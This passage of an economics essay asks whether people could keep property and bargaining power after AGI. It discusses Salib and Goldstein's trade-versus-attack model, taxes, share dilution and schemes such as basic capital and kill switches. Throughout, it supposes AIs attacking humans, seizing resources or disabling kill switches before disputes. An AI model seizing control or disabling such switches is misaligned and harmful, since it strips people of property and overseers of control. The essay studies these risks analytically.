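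A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But a court can enforce small contracts, such as one in which a person gives an AI computing time in return for a vaccine formula. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side would have 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace is still not certain, since a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Granting AIs rights could help by signaling that people intend to trade.

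The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. But if the discount rate is too high, no number of deals is enough. At one deal a week, an endless series of deals is worth more than 5,000 today only if the discount rate is below about 3 percent a year.

Trade also has to continue. If people ran out of land and machines to sell after 500 deals, AIs would gain only 1,500 from trading. If people had nothing to sell from the start, the payoffs would again be those in the table, where attacking is the better choice. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think human work could stay valuable long after AIs do every job better. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because human work doesn't use chips. An AI short of energy would rather use the energy itself than keep people alive with it. Even if a shortage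 of chips led AIs to hire people, the pay might not cover their food and rent.

AIs might leave people some property simply because fighting is destructive. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more. If AIs were 95 percent likely to win, they would expect 76 percent and would let people keep no more than 24 percent. If they were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 percent, they would let people keep no more than 1 percent.

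These numbers match the bleak view, because people keep only what they can secure through their work or their power to do damage. Assadi's argument matters most when people have neither, since it relies on what AIs fear other AIs might do to them.

Another argument for AI rights is that they would increase economic growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AIs would work harder and invent more if they could keep their earnings. Even if AIs consumed half of everything, people would gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 36 years if the economy grew 5 percent a year instead of 3. The essay proposes taxing large fortunes to address inequality between people and AIs, which assumes that people would still control taxation.

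### Losing property without a seizure

Governments could tax away people's property. Salib and Goldstein consider whether governments might do this to AIs, which would have no vote. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote either, but few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would end a profitable exchange. That incentive would not protect people who produce nothing.

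Suppose everyone pays a yearly tax of 6 percent on wealth. AI-run companies that earn 10 percent can pay it and still grow. A retired couple whose investments earn 5 percent must sell some of them each year to pay the tax, even before they buy food. The couple gradually lose what they own, even though the law treats them the same as the companies.

A family can lose its land to property tax even if the tax rate never changes. At a rate of 1 percent, a family owes $5,000 a year on a farm that is worth $500,000 and earns $20,000 a year. If solar developers bid the farm's price up to $4 million, the tax rises to $40,000 and the family has to sell or lease. Selling would make them rich, unlike the Native families who lost their plots over tax bills, but they would have no farmland of their own if food later became scarce. AIs with savings might oppose a tax on idle wealth because they could be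 idle themselves one day, but they would have no such reason to oppose a tax on farmland if only people owned farms.

Companies can shrink an owner's stake by issuing new shares, which is called dilution. Suppose a woman owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares. If its managers sell 9,000 new shares to an AI-run fund, her stake falls from 10% to 1%.

| Price of each new share | Value of her shares | Her share of the votes |
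|---|---|---|
| No new shares | $100,000 | 10% |
| $1,000, the fair price | $100,000 | 1% |
| $100 | $19,000 | 1% |

Today she could sue directors who sold shares that cheaply. In a market too fast and complicated for her to follow, she might not notice in time, or might be unable to show what a fair price was.

Political votes can also lose their effect even if people can still vote. Citizens might elect a government that promises each of them $30,000 a year from a tax on AI companies. If the companies can avoid the tax by moving their machines abroad, or AI-run tax offices do not collect it, the citizens will not get the money. Georgia similarly gave away the Cherokees' land even though they had won in the Supreme Court.

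Losses like these would alarm other owners less than an open seizure, so the fear Assadi relies on might never stop them.

### How much control citizens would have

Governments could prepare by giving people more control over capital, as well as income from it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they offer. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots able to do the work people do.

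| Scheme, from least control to most | What citizens receive | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Gifts from the owners of machines | Rich owners continuing to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | A government willing to pay and able to tax companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the government owns | A government that manages the shares for them |
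| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Companies and courts that respect small shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can direct, shut down or destroy | Switches that work when needed |

A fund or individual shares have one advantage over a basic income paid from taxes. If a company moves abroad, a government may lose the power to tax it, but shareholders should still receive dividends. A democratic fund that used its votes forcefully could, however, have more influence than millions of small shareholders. Individual shares may also come without votes, which would give their owners income but no say in how the company is run.

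### Whether more control is worth paying for

Basic income depends on the state still paying it, and companies still obeying the state, after most people's work has lost its value. Workers have been able to strike when a government ignored them. Trammell and Ho suggest that a kill switch would let people withdraw their capital as strikers withdraw their labor.

They also think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work. Even if control is valuable, the government could give people cash instead of buying control for them, and let them choose between voting shares, a family farm and a holiday.

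Suppose the government pays a woman $30,000 a year, and she invests $5,000 of it each year at 5 percent. After twenty years she has about $165,000, which earns roughly $8,300 a year even if the government stops paying. She might reasonably want that protection, or prefer to spend the money while her children are young.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the government might buy control for her anyway. People used to living on wages and trusting the state may save too little. Widespread ownership also protects everyone from a few very rich owners, so each person has too little reason to pay for it, as with the well that eight couples valued but none would maintain alone. A national fund can also invest in private companies that small savers cannot reach, and vote all its shares together.

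If Assadi is even partly right, ordinary shares have another advantage. A government can cut a basic income without taking anything from other owners, but cancelling ordinary shares would threaten everyone who holds them, including AIs if the law lets them own shares. People would therefore be safest holding the same kind of shares as powerful owners, because a government could single out a special class of shares for citizens almost as easily as a welfare payment.

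Kill switches would give people more bargaining power. In the war example, AIs certain of winning would let people keep only 1 percent of resources if they expected to lose only that much in the fight. If switches could destroy 20 percent, people could demand up to 20 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar emergency system that would cripple production of advanced chips, which AIs would need more than people do. But AIs would have a reason to disable the switches before any dispute began, and one reckless owner could cut off a hospital's power. The danger to ordinary life makes switches a poor first choice while courts and elections still work. Waiting until those institutions fail could be too late, though, because whoever had taken control would be unlikely to allow switches.

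### Finding out which safeguard holds

Researchers could test Assadi's argument in a simulated economy where AI systems earn and save, and newer systems gradually replace them. The systems would vote on whether to seize the savings of members, human or AI, who no longer work. If they protected every idle owner, Assadi's prediction would hold. If they seized the savings of all idle owners, Filan's line between producers and non-producers would be easy to draw. If they seized only the savings of idle people, they would have settled on a rule that only AIs may own property. Some systems may protect people because companies trained them to be kind. To allow for that, the researchers could run the same test with systems that do not expect anyone to replace them. If those systems seized far more, fear of later losing their own savings would explain much of the first group's restraint.

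Stock markets could give an early warning of dilution and similar losses. Some companies have both voting and non-voting shares that pay the same dividends. If the voting shares became much more expensive than the non-voting ones as AI took over management, that would probably mean investors expected whoever controlled those companies to take value from everyone else.

Governments could also try different schemes before people depend on them completely. One region might pay residents cash, while a similar region gave them ordinary shares with the same expected income. When public money ran short, researchers could compare what residents of each region lost. If the government cut the cash and left the shares alone, owning capital would have been worth the extra cost. If it cut the cash and taxed the shares just as heavily, legal ownership would have added little protection, and people would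 have more reason to consider physical control of machines.
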